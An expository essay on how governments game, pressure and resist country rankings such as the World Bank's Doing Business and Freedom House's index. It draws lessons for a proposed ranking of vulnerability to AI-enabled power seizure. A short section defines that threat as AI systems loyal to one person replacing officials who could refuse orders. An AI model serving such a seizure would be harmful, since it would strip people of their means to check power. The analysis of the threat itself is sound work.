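# How governments game and resist country risk rankings, and what this means for a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure

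## What country rankings measure and who publishes them

A country ranking is a list, usually published once a year, that orders states by a score. Such lists now cover, among other things, how free a country's people are, how long it takes to open a business there and how likely a coup is. Political scientists also call them global performance indicators. In *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, Kelley and Simmons (2019) say the publishers include intergovernmental organisations, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), private firms and even states. They argue that the lists get most of their influence from repetition, because governments start to worry about how they look in a comparison made every year. Cooley and Snyder (2015) observed that officials use the ratings as benchmarks, scholars use them to compare countries, and journalists routinely cite them as authoritative.

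Some governments respond to country rankings by reforming. Others raise their score without changing what it measures, put pressure on the publisher, or openly attack the ranking. Which response they choose matters to anyone considering a new and more sensitive ranking of countries by their vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure, meaning the illegitimate taking of state power with decisive help from artificial intelligence.

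### How a ranking is built

A publisher starts with a concept too broad to measure directly, such as freedom, and breaks it into indicators. Each indicator is one measured item, such as the number of days it takes to register a firm. The data can come from the text of laws, official statistics, expert questionnaires, or surveys of ordinary people and businesses. Each source has drawbacks. Anyone can check what a law says, but the police may ignore it. Official statistics come from the government being assessed. Experts are cheap to ask, but there are few of them, and a proper survey in every country is expensive.

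Some sources measure what the law says (de jure) and others measure what happens in practice (de facto), and law and practice can diverge widely. The World Bank, a development lender owned by its member governments, used to estimate the time needed to start a business in two ways. For its *Doing Business* ranking it asked experts how long the official steps should take. For its separate Enterprise Surveys it asked managers how long they had actually waited for an operating licence. An outside review that the Bank commissioned, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), cites a comparison of the two sources in which the correlation across countries was nearly zero. A reader who took the legal figure for the practical one would therefore have learned almost nothing about real waiting times. The low correlation doesn't prove that either set of figures was wrong, because the questions,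 the firms and the people answering all differed.

Once the data are in, the publisher has to put days, percentages and expert ratings on a common scale. *Doing Business* used a formula that many indices share in some form:

score = 100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best)

Here y is the country's figure, and "worst" and "best" are the ends of the range, so every result falls between 0 and 100. The publisher then weights each indicator, adds the weighted results into a composite index, and ranks the countries by it.

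To see what can happen next, suppose an index scores three invented countries on two equally weighted indicators. The first is the number of days it takes to register a firm, where 60 days scores 0 and 10 days scores 100. The second is an expert rating of the courts from 0 to 4, where each point is worth 25.

| Country | Year 1: days, court rating | Year 1: score and rank | Year 2: days, court rating | Year 2: score and rank |
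|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldoria | 20 days, 2 | 65 (1st) | 18 days, 2 | 67 (3rd) |
| Brennland | 25 days, 2 | 60 (2nd) | 15 days, 2 | 70 (1st) |
| Castovia | 40 days, 3 | 57.5 (3rd) | 30 days, 3 | 67.5 (2nd) |

Aldoria's score rose, but it fell from first place to last because its neighbours improved faster. No country's courts got better or worse, so the changes in rank come entirely from registration times. Aldoria trails Castovia by half a point in the second year, so cutting its registration time by one more day would have lifted it to second.

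The order also depends on the weights. If the publisher decides that courts matter three times as much as registration, Castovia leads the second year with 71.25, and Brennland drops to 60. The publisher can't determine the right weighting from the data. Equal weights are also a choice, and they can produce odd results when applied in layers. *Doing Business* averaged 41 components into ten indicators and then averaged the ten, so each part of its tax indicator made up one fortieth of a country's total, only because that indicator had four parts.

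A ranking can also depend on which of two defensible averages the publisher uses. With an ordinary (arithmetic) mean, a strong result in one area makes up for a weak one elsewhere. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises uneven scores. In the example, it would leave Brennland and Castovia tied in the second year. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues, presents a pilot index of 27 countries in which New Zealand ranked 10th under the arithmetic mean and 19th under the geometric mean. The paper reports that the order was otherwise almost always robust to its other technical choices.

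In parts of real rankings, many countries have nearly the same score, so a small change in one country's score can move it several places. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a private research firm, lowered the United States' score in its Democracy Index for 2025 by 0.2 points out of 10, and the country fell from 28th to 34th (EIU, 2026).

More fundamentally, someone must decide which direction counts as better. Broome and Quirk, in *The politics of numbers*, describe benchmarking as converting contentious normative agendas into numbers. For example, one component of *Doing Business* covered both whether a plaintiff can have a defendant's movable property attached before trial and whether a woman's testimony carries the same weight in court as a man's. Scoring that component required deciding whether pretrial attachment is good or bad and how much of it would offset unequal testimony. Alfaro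 and colleagues raised such questions about the whole exercise and concluded that ranking countries takes the publisher from measurement into policy prescription.

### Doing Business

*Doing Business* began as an index that World Bank researchers built for the Bank's *World Development Report* of 2002. The index covered five topics: starting a firm, borrowing, hiring workers, enforcing contracts and going bankrupt. It became a separate report in 2004, according to Alfaro and colleagues, and grew to eleven topics, ten of which counted towards the ranking. By the World Bank's count, the report covered 190 economies. The Bank discontinued it in 2021, after staff reported irregularities in the data.

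Comparing business rules across 190 economies is awkward because the typical firm in one country may be rare in another. The Bank therefore invented a firm and asked about the same one everywhere. For most topics, it was a limited liability company in the country's largest business city, with no foreign owners. For taxes, it made ceramic flower pots and employed 60 people. For insolvency, it ran a hotel with 201 employees and couldn't pay its bank. Respondents had to assume that the firm obeyed every rule, including rules that real firms in their country routinely ignored.

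This makes *Doing Business* mostly a de jure ranking. The Bank's team disagreed and called some of its measures de facto, but the outside reviewers rejected that label because an expert's estimate of how long an imaginary firm would need to follow every procedure doesn't record anyone's experience. The reviewers' argument is stronger, and it matters in practice because a government can change an expert's answer by changing a rule, whether or not any real business notices.

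Contributors, who were experts from outside the Bank, filled in the questionnaires. Many worked for law firms; others were accountants, architects or freight forwarders, and some were public officials such as registrars and customs officers. The Bank sent its questionnaires to more than 15,000 contributors, an average of just over seven for each topic in each economy. Across all topics, about 14 percent of economies had only one or two respondents, and for the indicator on protecting minority investors the share was 22 percent. In those economies, one or two people could determine the country's figure. Alfaro and colleagues also found no clear record of how the Bank chose its contributors and no public list from which it drew them.

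### Freedom in the World

Freedom House, an NGO in Washington, has published *Freedom in the World* since the early 1970s, and the first edition covered 1972. Raymond Gastil, a specialist in regional studies, devised the method and produced the survey until 1989, when a larger team of in-house analysts took over. The 2026 edition covers 195 countries and 13 territories.

Analysts for Freedom House (2026) answer 25 questions about each country and give each answer 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 100. Ten questions cover political rights (40 points) and fifteen cover civil liberties (60 points). An extra question can deduct up to four points where someone is forcibly changing a region's population, so the lowest possible total is −4. Freedom House considers both law and practice but puts more emphasis on practice.

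Freedom House uses the two totals to label each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It gives political rights and civil liberties equal weight in the label, although political rights are scored out of 40 and civil liberties out of 60. A political rights point therefore counts roughly one and a half times as much towards the label as a civil liberties point, which the 100-point total doesn't show.

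A change in a country's score also doesn't always change its label. In Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), Fiji and Malawi went from Partly Free to Free, Malawi after an election in which the sitting president accepted defeat. The United States fell to 81 points, its lowest score since the 100-point system began in 2002, but remained Free. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reported that this put it level with South Africa. Journalists will compare countries whether or not the publisher emphasizes their order.

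Freedom House's scores are judgements, and it concedes that some subjectivity is unavoidable. The 2026 edition involved 134 analysts and 28 expert advisers. An analyst proposes scores, then defends them at a regional review meeting with advisers and Freedom House staff, who make the final decisions. Everyone starts from last year's score and normally changes it only if something that happened during the year justifies a change. This discourages arbitrary changes, but it probably also means that an old mistake can survive for a long time, since no new event is needed to justify keeping a score.

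Freedom House asks the public for donations, and its *FAQ* attributes the shortened country reports of 2025 and 2026 to budget constraints. Because it grades the world's governments from Washington, critics can easily say that it favours American values. Freedom House answers that it took its indicators from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Whether its scores actually favour the United States is a separate, empirical question.

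### What a government can do to a publisher

Governments that disliked their *Doing Business* scores could use their position as shareholders in the World Bank, which published the ranking, to press for changes. They have no ownership stake in Freedom House, so they need other ways to contest its labels.

The World Bank's member states supply its capital and sit on its board, so they can attach conditions to their money. In March 2020 the Bank's president promised the US Treasury Secretary an outside review of the tax-rate component of *Doing Business*. The promise was part of a deal over American support for new capital for the Bank's private-sector arm, according to a US House committee press release cited by Alfaro and colleagues. The deal was not secret, and the demand was reasonable enough, since two earlier reviews had already advised the Bank to drop that component. The Bank also had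 reason to please the countries it ranked, because it lends to many of them. A draft internal evaluation counted 681 projects, worth $15.5 billion, that used *Doing Business* in their justification, goals or monitoring.

When one government rates others, disputes over the ratings are diplomatic from the start. A familiar example is the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which sorts governments into tiers. A less prominent one is *De mest risikable politiske regimer i 2025* ("The riskiest political regimes in 2025"), published by EIFO, Denmark's state export and investment fund. EIFO's model uses the type of government, the strength of its institutions, the economy and past instability to estimate the risk to a regime's survival. A regime that resents its place has no vote in the fund, but it can complain through its embassy in Copenhagen and perhaps make business harder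 for Danish exporters. The Danish state cannot easily deny responsibility for the rating.

Private firms are less exposed to diplomatic pressure but more exposed to commercial pressure. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which belongs to the same group as *The Economist*, scores 167 countries on democracy out of 10 (The Common Sense, *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, 2026). Governments can refuse to buy from a firm like this or make it hard for the firm to operate in their territory. How often such threats would work depends on how much of the firm's revenue comes from the governments it offends.

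NGOs have no shareholders for governments to pressure and often little to sell. But a hostile government can refuse visas to their staff, block their websites or frighten the local people who talk to them. A government that funds an NGO can also withdraw its funding.

University projects spread their exposure to government pressure across more people. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to measure over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, according to its *Democracy Report 2026*. That is an average of about twenty experts per country or territory, though they needn't all answer the same questions. Silencing or bribing one of them should change less than winning over the only lawyer who answered a *Doing Business* questionnaire. Experts who live under the governments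 they rate are still vulnerable, and so is the projects' funding, because research grants are often public money.

### AI-enabled power seizure

AI-enabled power seizure is the illegitimate taking of state power by a person or small group with decisive help from AI systems. The person might be a general, the head of an AI company, or an elected president who uses AI to escape the limits of the office. Incidental use of AI, such as a junta drafting its first communiqué with a chatbot, doesn't count. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse them, and the worry is that AI systems loyal to one person might do that work instead. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define a broader danger, in which AI lets a few actors disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Their definition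 includes economic dominance without any seizure of the state, but it excludes a seizure that collapses after a month, which would still count as an AI-enabled power seizure.

There appears to be no established public ranking of countries by vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure. Some rankings sound similar but measure other things. The *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), now in its eighth edition, ranks governments by how ready they are to use AI, and a state could be extremely ready yet highly vulnerable to a power seizure. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), ranks 80 countries by their AI policies and practices.

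The closest ranking to one of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure is the 27-country pilot in which New Zealand moved nine places. It scores vulnerability to AI-amplified democratic backsliding, the erosion of democratic practice, using inequality, the information environment, divisions within the elite, weak state capacity and polarisation. Denmark came out safest with 86.2 and China most exposed with 28.6. Snell and colleagues call it an early pilot, invite pushback and acknowledge that it leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch. That omission may be tolerable when measuring backsliding in general, but it leaves out one of the main routes to power seizure.

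Older coup forecasts can't simply stand in for a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* ranked 161 countries using a model that its forecasters could test against past coups. Their forecast for 2016 ranked Turkey 11th for the risk of a failed coup, and Turkey had one that year. A ranking for AI-enabled power seizure would have no known cases to test against, so its publisher would be asking governments to accept bad scores based on theory.

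## How a published ranking changes government behaviour

A ranking has no legal force, and few publishers can reward or punish a government directly. Governments respond mainly because other people read the ranking, including voters, investors, aid agencies and rival governments. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking is a well-studied example. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports that the Bank has no explicit mandate over its members' business regulations, yet by 2015 more than 50 governments had a committee that used the ranking's indicators to plan reforms.

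### Why rankings carry weight

Kelley and Simmons attribute the influence of rankings to framing, authority and, above all, repeated comparison. Framing means that the publisher defines the problem. *Doing Business*, for example, rewarded almost any policy that reduced the time or cost of running a business and gave no credit for protecting workers or the environment. A government that tries to rise in such a ranking has already accepted that fewer procedures are better, regardless of their purpose.

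A publisher also gains authority as more people use its list. In *Governance by other Means* (2021), Kelley and Simmons argue that rankings let international organisations shape policy without issuing rules, partly because information meets less resistance than a directive. Broome, Homolar and Kranke are more critical in *Bad science*, which describes the Bank's ranking as a form of indirect power and argues that international organisations produce benchmarks to reinforce their standing as experts.

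By comparing countries, a ranking also gives leaders a specific position to aim for. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he wanted his country to be in the top ten of *Doing Business* by 2010, and no other Middle Eastern country to have a better investment climate by 2007.

World Bank staff wrote in 2005 that politicians and journalists found a single rank easy to understand, and that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." In 2013, after Chinese pressure, a review panel recommended that the Bank drop the rankings, but the Bank kept them. *The Janus Face of Valuation* (2023) attributes the power of such lists to a common metric, a simple visual format and regular publication, and notes that critics often object to the same features. If that is right, a publisher that removes the features its critics dislike will lose some of its influence.

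### How the pressure reaches a government

One way a published ranking influences governments is through domestic politics. Few voters know how their country's business rules compare with those of other countries, so a rank gives opposition parties and business groups something new to quote. In an experiment with Indian citizens, Doshi and colleagues told everyone that India ranked 130th but varied what they said about China. Hearing that China ranked high made people attach more importance to improving India's position.

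Leaders also sometimes promote their own priorities under cover of an outside demand, Kelley told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal. A president who already wants to simplify permits can tell reluctant ministries that the country is falling behind in the ranking. The ranking may then speed up the reform or change its details, but it isn't the original reason for it.

Officials also have reputations to protect, and some indicators are narrow enough to identify the office responsible. If registering a firm takes 40 days in one country and five next door, the head of the companies registry will have to explain the difference. That gives the registry a reason to act before the next edition, even if some of its staff profit from the delays.

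A government that believes a better rank will attract investors will pursue one, whether or not investors look at the ranking. Aleksandar Vucic, then Serbia's prime minister, said that a place in the top 30 would help the country attract foreign and domestic capital. Lenders, by contrast, can write an indicator into the terms of a project, which gives a poor score direct financial consequences.

Foreign governments can do the same with aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used several *Doing Business* indicators when it decided which countries to fund. In the same interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kelley also said that countries dislike being grouped with certain others, and pointed to Freedom House's labels.

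Beaumont and Towns (2021), in *The Rankings Game*, think that research on rankings concentrates too much on the publisher. They compare rankings to sport, with publishers as referees, governments as players, and the media and public as the audience. Their main addition is coaches, the consultants who are paid to help governments respond to rankings and therefore benefit when the rankings continue. Their example is Sweden, which has a reputation for careful policymaking but took part in "nation brand" rankings of countries' images even though the effort didn't seem to meet its stated goals. A government can keep trying to improve a doubtful score because people inside and outside the state have come to depend on that work.

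### The evidence from Doing Business

A ranking can't affect anyone who hasn't heard of it, so Doshi and colleagues first measured how much attention *Doing Business* received. They searched more than 50,000 online media sources for mentions of it and its seven closest rivals from 2010 to 2017. *Doing Business* had 28,798 mentions, about 65 percent of the total for all eight.

They then looked at English-language press stories from 2016 and found 51, covering 26 countries, that directly cited high-ranking officials on *Doing Business*. Heads of state accounted for 14 percent of those officials, and ministers or deputy ministers for another 47 percent. In half the countries, officials publicly committed the government to a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th, and Russia's had decreed a climb from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. These stories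 show that some leaders took the ranking very seriously, but not how many didn't, because officials who ignored it would not have appeared in the sample.

The reform committees are better evidence because they required staff and work. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with a committee made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere. They rose by 11 places, while countries without one fell by 13. With normalised rankings the gap was smaller, with a rise of 10 against a fall of 5. Each reform also seemed to improve a country's rank by more, about 1.03 places in countries with a committee and 0.55 in the others. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees chose reforms strategically, with the ranking in mind.

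That is plausible, but governments chose whether to have a committee, and those that did were probably keener on reform already, even though the two groups started with similar incomes, growth, political systems and ranks. The list of committees dates from 2015 and doesn't show when each one began, so some may have been set up after the improvement credited to them. A larger gain per reform could mean either that the committees picked better reforms or that they picked the ones the Bank happened to count.

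A more direct test is whether reform sped up once the Bank began to rank countries. The Bank had published data on starting a business since 2002, but it didn't release a full ranking until 2006. Doshi and colleagues recovered the early figures from an internet archive and examined four measures in 134 countries. Their model controlled for each country's income, growth, political system, World Bank loans and figure from the year before. They ran it with and without a time trend, because the barriers to starting a business were already falling before 2006. The percentages below are converted from their logarithmic estimates.

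| Measure of starting a business | Change after ranking began, no time trend | Change after ranking began, with time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −9.7% | 0.0% |
| Cost | −10.9% | −5.1% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −1.9% |
| Number of days | −8.2% | −3.2% |

Including the trend reduces most of these effects by at least half. In the second column, the estimates for capital and days are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and those for cost and procedures are significant only at the 10 percent level rather than the usual 5 percent. The cost and procedures effects are also small, as Doshi and colleagues acknowledge, although small yearly effects can accumulate. If these estimates are right, the cost of starting a business would eventually settle about 15 percent lower, and the number of procedures about 9 percent lower.

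Doshi and colleagues call this a hard test for their theory because the Bank introduced the ranking gradually. It published data in 2002, a report in 2004 and lists of the best and worst performers in 2005. Some governments may have reacted before the full ranking appeared, which would make the measured break in 2006 too small. The break could also be too large, because the Bank began ranking every country in the same year. That leaves no unranked group for comparison, so any other worldwide change around 2006 would look like an effect of the ranking. The result is therefore consistent with a modest effect but can't establish one on its own.

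### What a rank does to investors

Several economists have found that countries with better *Doing Business* ranks attract more foreign investment. These studies can't show whether investors respond to the rank or to the business conditions behind it. To separate the two, Doshi and colleagues asked 150 American investment professionals about an unnamed emerging market. All had more than five years' experience, and most were portfolio managers.

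All participants saw the same four facts about a country's economy, taken from India: growth of 7 percent, inflation of 6 percent, unemployment of 10 percent and an average income of $6,000. One group saw only these facts. A second group also learned that the country ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, the Indian government's target, and a third learned that it ranked 130th, India's starting position. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to recommend investing there.

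Participants who saw the imaginary country ranked 30th gave it ratings 1.13 points higher, on average, than those who saw it ranked 130th. Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence in the paper, though it measures only stated intentions. Investors making real decisions have far more information, so a rank presumably counts for less. Doshi and colleagues say the experiment doesn't prove that a higher rank increases investment.

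The comparison with the group that saw no rank is more surprising. A rank of 130 lowered the average rating by 0.98 points, but a rank of 30 raised it by only 0.15, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So nearly all of the difference came from the harm done by a bad rank. (The harm itself is a little less certain than the paper's text suggests. The text reports significance at the 1 percent level in all four tests, but in the version with control variables the gap shrinks to 0.59 points, with a p-value of 0.096.)

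If real investors behave like those in the experiment, a badly ranked government would gain almost as much if the ranking disappeared as it would by climbing 100 places. It could escape the damage by reforming, but discrediting the publisher may be easier.

### India's campaign to climb

The same pressures were at work inside India's government. Late in his campaign to become prime minister, Narendra Modi blamed the governing Congress Party for the country's poor *Doing Business* rank. After taking office in 2014, he promised to raise India from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. Doshi and colleagues traced the effort through Indian media and official documents, and deliberately excluded the World Bank's own account.

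The Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, called high-level meetings about the rank. About a month after Modi's announcement, the industry department published 46 proposals for several ministries, and the proposals matched the Bank's indicators almost exactly. The government adopted many of the proposals. It put licence applications online, simplified trade documents and cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one.

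Indian states control much of the country's regulation, so the central government copied the Bank's method. State leaders agreed to a 98-point plan in December 2014, and with the Bank's help the central government scored each state on its compliance. Seven of the top ten states in one edition had governments led by Modi's party, the BJP. Doshi and colleagues suggest that this might reflect party discipline or a wish to reward allies. Before an election in Bihar, the finance minister used the state's 21st place to attack its chief minister, and contrasted Bihar with Gujarat, which ranked first and which Modi used to run.

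India later rose 30 places in one year and entered the top 100 for the first time. Modi gave a major speech about it while economic growth was at a three-year low. His opponent Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether business had become easier for them. By then both men treated the rank as something that could win or lose votes.

Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have been a reformer anyway, and that the ranking mostly influenced which reforms he chose. This seems sensible, because a leader who cared only about business conditions might have started with slow courts or unreliable electricity, which take years to improve. The close match between the 46 proposals and the Bank's indicators suggests that the government drew its agenda from the questionnaire. Indian officials also lobbied the *Doing Business* team directly with lists of what they had done. Such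 lobbying can correct mistakes in the data, but it also gives a government a chance to argue for a better score.

### Why the money mattered

The World Bank's own use of the ranking gave governments more reason to care about their position. In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022), the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group counted 676 projects informed by *Doing Business* between fiscal years 2010 and 2020 (the draft that Alfaro and colleagues cited had 681). These projects totalled $15.5 billion, including loans, advice and technical assistance. Through them, the Bank lent to 97 countries and gave advice or analysis to 126.

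The $15.5 billion in projects "informed by" *Doing Business* didn't necessarily depend on countries' ranks, but the connection gave governments a practical reason to care about their scores. A finance minister could tell colleagues that a better score would help the country's case with its lender, and a ministry with a funded reform project had staff and deadlines it would otherwise have lacked.

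The same incentive encourages gaming. A lender that judges progress by the score will reward a rise from 60 to 70 whether or not firms notice a difference. If a cosmetic change is easier than a real one, higher stakes make the cosmetic change more attractive too. Beaumont and Towns connect this to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption. Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it, although Kelley has said that there are individual accounts of it. An average across all countries could easily miss a few governments that had become very good at gaming.

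The Bank's evaluators advised against using global indicators of this kind as explicit goals, or as the measure of progress, in projects and country strategies. They said this was because reforms are specific to each country, but following their advice would also weaken the incentive to game the score.

### Where rankings have less effect

The evaluators agreed that *Doing Business* motivated governments and found that some reform agencies went on to tackle problems outside the ranking. But the ranking's agenda had little relevance where deeper structural or institutional problems held businesses back. A shorter registration form, for example, doesn't help much in a country without a reliable power supply. The effect could also fade after governments had made the easy changes, because the remaining ones were too difficult or the main obstacle was something the Bank didn't measure.

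Rankings should matter least to governments that don't care what the rankings' readers think. A regime that finances itself without foreign investors and doesn't face competitive elections has little to fear from a low ranking. Governments can also care about some audiences more than others. India's government courted the readers of *Doing Business* but has disputed the country's democracy ratings. Kelley expects that as indices multiply, governments will answer a bad result in one index by citing a better result in another.

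Governments can easily ignore publishers without standing. In the media search by Doshi and colleagues, the *Forbes* list of the best countries for business received 126 mentions, less than half a percent of the *Doing Business* total. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kelley said that many indices attract hardly any attention, and Simmons said that about 95 percent of the indices they had counted came from highly developed countries. Governments elsewhere can use that imbalance to question a publisher's right to judge them.

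For a ranking to prompt reform, a government must also be able to improve its score. In 2002 only 13 percent of countries required fewer than six procedures to start a business, but by 2014 half did, and a country that has already cut the number to one or two has almost no room left to improve. A government may also be unable to change some indicators within a term of office, such as the quality of its courts or the depth of its ethnic divisions. A poor rank based on these indicators can still embarrass the government or put off investors. Since reform won't improve the score in time, the government can only accept it, ask the publisher to change it, or try to persuade readers that it is wrong.

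## How governments raise a score without changing what it measures

A government that can't fix its courts before a ranking's next edition may still be able to raise its score. It is gaming the ranking if it does this without a matching improvement in what the score should measure. Methods range from a ministry merging two forms that applicants already handed in together to a statistical office inventing economic growth figures. The milder methods are legal and sometimes useful, so it can be hard to tell reform from gaming.

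### Why cosmetic changes are attractive

A small model with invented numbers helps explain the temptation. It draws loosely on the work of the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who studied how people divide their effort among tasks when an employer can measure some better than others.

Suppose a government gains b for every point it adds to its score. It can earn points through real improvement (q) or cosmetic improvement (g), and the publisher can't tell the two apart. Both get more expensive as the government does more of them, because it makes the easy changes first. The government chooses q and g to get the largest value of:

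b(q + g) − cq·q²/2 − cg·g²/2

The parameters cq and cg determine how quickly the cost of each kind of improvement rises. One more point of real improvement costs cq·q, so the government keeps making real improvements until that cost equals b. This gives q = b/cq, and the same reasoning gives g = b/cg. The cosmetic share of the total is cq/(cq + cg).

If b = 9, cq = 9 and cg = 1, the government makes 1 point of real improvement and 9 points of cosmetic improvement, so 90 percent of its gain is cosmetic. If the publisher then starts auditing governments' claims, and faking becomes as hard as reforming (cg = 9), the cosmetic share falls to 50 percent and the total gain falls from 10 points to 2. Someone who sees only the scores might think reform has collapsed, but the country is still making 1 point of real improvement.

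The value of a point, b, doesn't affect the cosmetic share. If b doubles to 18 and there are no audits, the government makes 2 real points and 18 cosmetic ones. Raising b therefore produces more real reform, but the score also overstates that reform by more points. Making real reform easier works better. If outside help lowers cq from 9 to 3, real improvement triples and the cosmetic share falls from 90 to 75 percent.

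So far, cosmetic work hasn't taken anything away from real work, but in practice the same few officials may have to do both. Suppose the government can spend at most 9 on the two together, when it would have spent 45 with no limit and no audits.

| Situation | Real points | Cosmetic points | Total | Cosmetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits, no spending limit | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Audits, no spending limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
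| No audits, spending limit of 9 | 0.45 | 4.02 | 4.47 | 90% |
| Audits, spending limit of 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

In the model, when cosmetic work and real improvement share one budget, cosmetic work displaces more than half of the real improvement, and audits restore it. Audits are therefore more useful when a government is short of staff or money. The model leaves out governments that want better courts regardless of their score, and these would do more real work than it predicts.

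### Small changes to scored items

The mildest method is to make an easy change that earns points. Alfaro and colleagues, the outside reviewers of *Doing Business*, wrote that some countries reportedly adjusted minor technical details to improve their rank. They didn't name the countries.

Governments could easily change one scored item, paid-in minimum capital, which was the money founders had to deposit before they could register a company. A parliament can abolish such a requirement with a single amendment. *Doing Business Reform Advisory Ten Year Results* (2020), from FIAS, an advisory programme of the World Bank Group, reports that reforms brought the average requirement in Europe and Central Asia below the world average by 2018. Abolishing the requirement can help founders, who no longer have to lock up savings. But if registrars had ignored it for years, abolishing it would raise the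 score but change little in practice.

The Bank wrote its scoring rules to avoid rewarding some changes. From the 2010 edition, a government gained nothing by lowering its minimum wage below $1.25 a day, adjusted for local prices. In the tax indicator, any total tax rate up to 26.1 percent of profits received full marks. A government with a rate of 30 percent could earn points by cutting it to 26.1 percent, but none by cutting it further. This limited the incentive to cut taxes, but it also gave finance ministries an exact target.

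A country's rank can also rise faster than its rules improve even if its government hasn't gamed the ranking. The World Bank attributed India's jump from 130th to 100th to sustained reform. *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) cites a recalculation by Sandefur and Wadhwa that applied one method to all the years and showed a much smaller rise. A good part of the jump therefore came from changes in how the Bank calculated the ranking.

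### Laws that nobody applies

A legislature can copy a good law from abroad in a few months. Training inspectors and judges to apply it may take a decade, but an index that scores the text of laws awards the points immediately.

The World Bank's indicator on employing workers rewarded flexible labour rules. A government could apparently keep a minimum wage law on its books, ignore it, and still score as well as a country with no minimum wage. The Bank closed this gap by denying the top score to any country that had a legal mechanism for setting a minimum wage but didn't enforce it. The fix came late, at about the time the Bank was removing the indicator from the overall ranking.

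Environmental audits are a well-documented example of a rule that exists mainly on paper. Kar and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Duflo and colleagues, who found that the emissions firms reported in these audits had very little relation to their actual emissions. The reported figures clustered just below the legal limit. Many firms reported more pollution than they produced, which suggests that nobody had measured anything. An index based only on whether a country had an audit system would have given full credit. The study doesn't show that the government wanted this result, and the firms had their own reasons to prefer audits that found nothing.

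### Reform where the publisher looks

For most topics, *Doing Business* collected data only from a country's largest business city, or from the two largest in 11 economies. A government could open fast registration offices in those cities, leave provincial offices as they were, and receive the same score as a government that had reformed the whole country. There is little public evidence that governments have done this deliberately. India at least partly did the opposite. Its central government scored every state on a common reform plan, even though the Bank looked at no more than two cities in any country.

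A government could also exploit the Bank's detailed description of its imaginary company by speeding up procedures only for domestically owned limited liability companies. In countries where few real firms fit that description, hardly any would benefit.

Tunisia under President Ben Ali shows how differently a state can treat firms under the same rules. Kar and colleagues cite research which found that companies connected to his family were heavily favoured and made higher profits, especially in heavily regulated sectors. The family did this to get rich, not to improve Tunisia's ranking. But a state that can favour the president's relatives can presumably also favour the kind of firm described in a ranking's questionnaire.

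### Ranking units and paid advice

Once a government has staff whose job is to raise its rank, they can search for easy points instead of finding them by chance. The reform committees that many governments set up for *Doing Business* learned which items counted and which ministry controlled each one. A committee can use that knowledge for real reform, for example when its head makes two ministries share a form that they have refused to share for years. It can also use it to list the changes that earn the most points for the least work.

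Governments could get help with *Doing Business* reforms from the World Bank itself. Its advisory service, FIAS, ran a programme on these reforms for a decade, and the FIAS report lists the ten countries that improved most in the ranking. The report also tracks how far OHADA, which writes common business law for a group of mostly West and Central African states, carried out the programme's recommendations.

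Some middle-income and rich countries paid the World Bank for advice on improving their *Doing Business* scores. Alfaro and colleagues found such arrangements in several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, and called them an apparent conflict of interest because the Bank was coaching governments for a fee and then grading them. An adviser who knows the questionnaire may well notice a real obstacle to business, but a government that pays for a higher score will probably judge the adviser by whether the score rises.

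In some cases the ranking discouraged better policy. World Bank executive directors and the fiscal department of the International Monetary Fund told the reviewers that some governments had resisted sound technical advice, especially on taxes, because it conflicted with the deregulation that the index rewarded. For example, a government that needs more revenue for roads might reject a sensible tax because the tax would lower its score. This is worse than the crowding out in the model, where cosmetic work only uses up resources, because it gives the government a reason to avoid the real improvement altogether.

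### Pressure on contributors

Officials can try to raise a score by pressuring the people who report the facts behind it. Alfaro and colleagues learned of multiple cases in which national governments had tried to manipulate *Doing Business* scores by pressuring individual contributors. World Bank staff mentioned several countries where they believed officials had told contributors how to answer.

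This evidence is serious but thin. The reviewers knew of no public documentation of the cases and had little information about how common the problem was or when it occurred. Bank staff may have had some reason to emphasise outside interference, since their own team was under scrutiny for altering data. But staff could report only the pressure they noticed, and they would have had difficulty spotting a contributor who gave in quietly.

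Contributors could stay anonymous, but some allowed the Bank to publish their names. The reviewers were unsure whether governments had pressed only the named contributors. Even without pressure from officials, a tax lawyer in a small capital who depends on the tax office's goodwill may decide that 20 days is a safer answer than 40. Alfaro and colleagues noted that fear of retaliation could influence answers in this way.

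Some contributors worked for the government, and the Bank's April 2021 manual still gave governments a central role in nominating respondents. It makes sense to ask a land registry which documents it requires, but asking how quickly it processes them is riskier because the registry is then rating its own performance.

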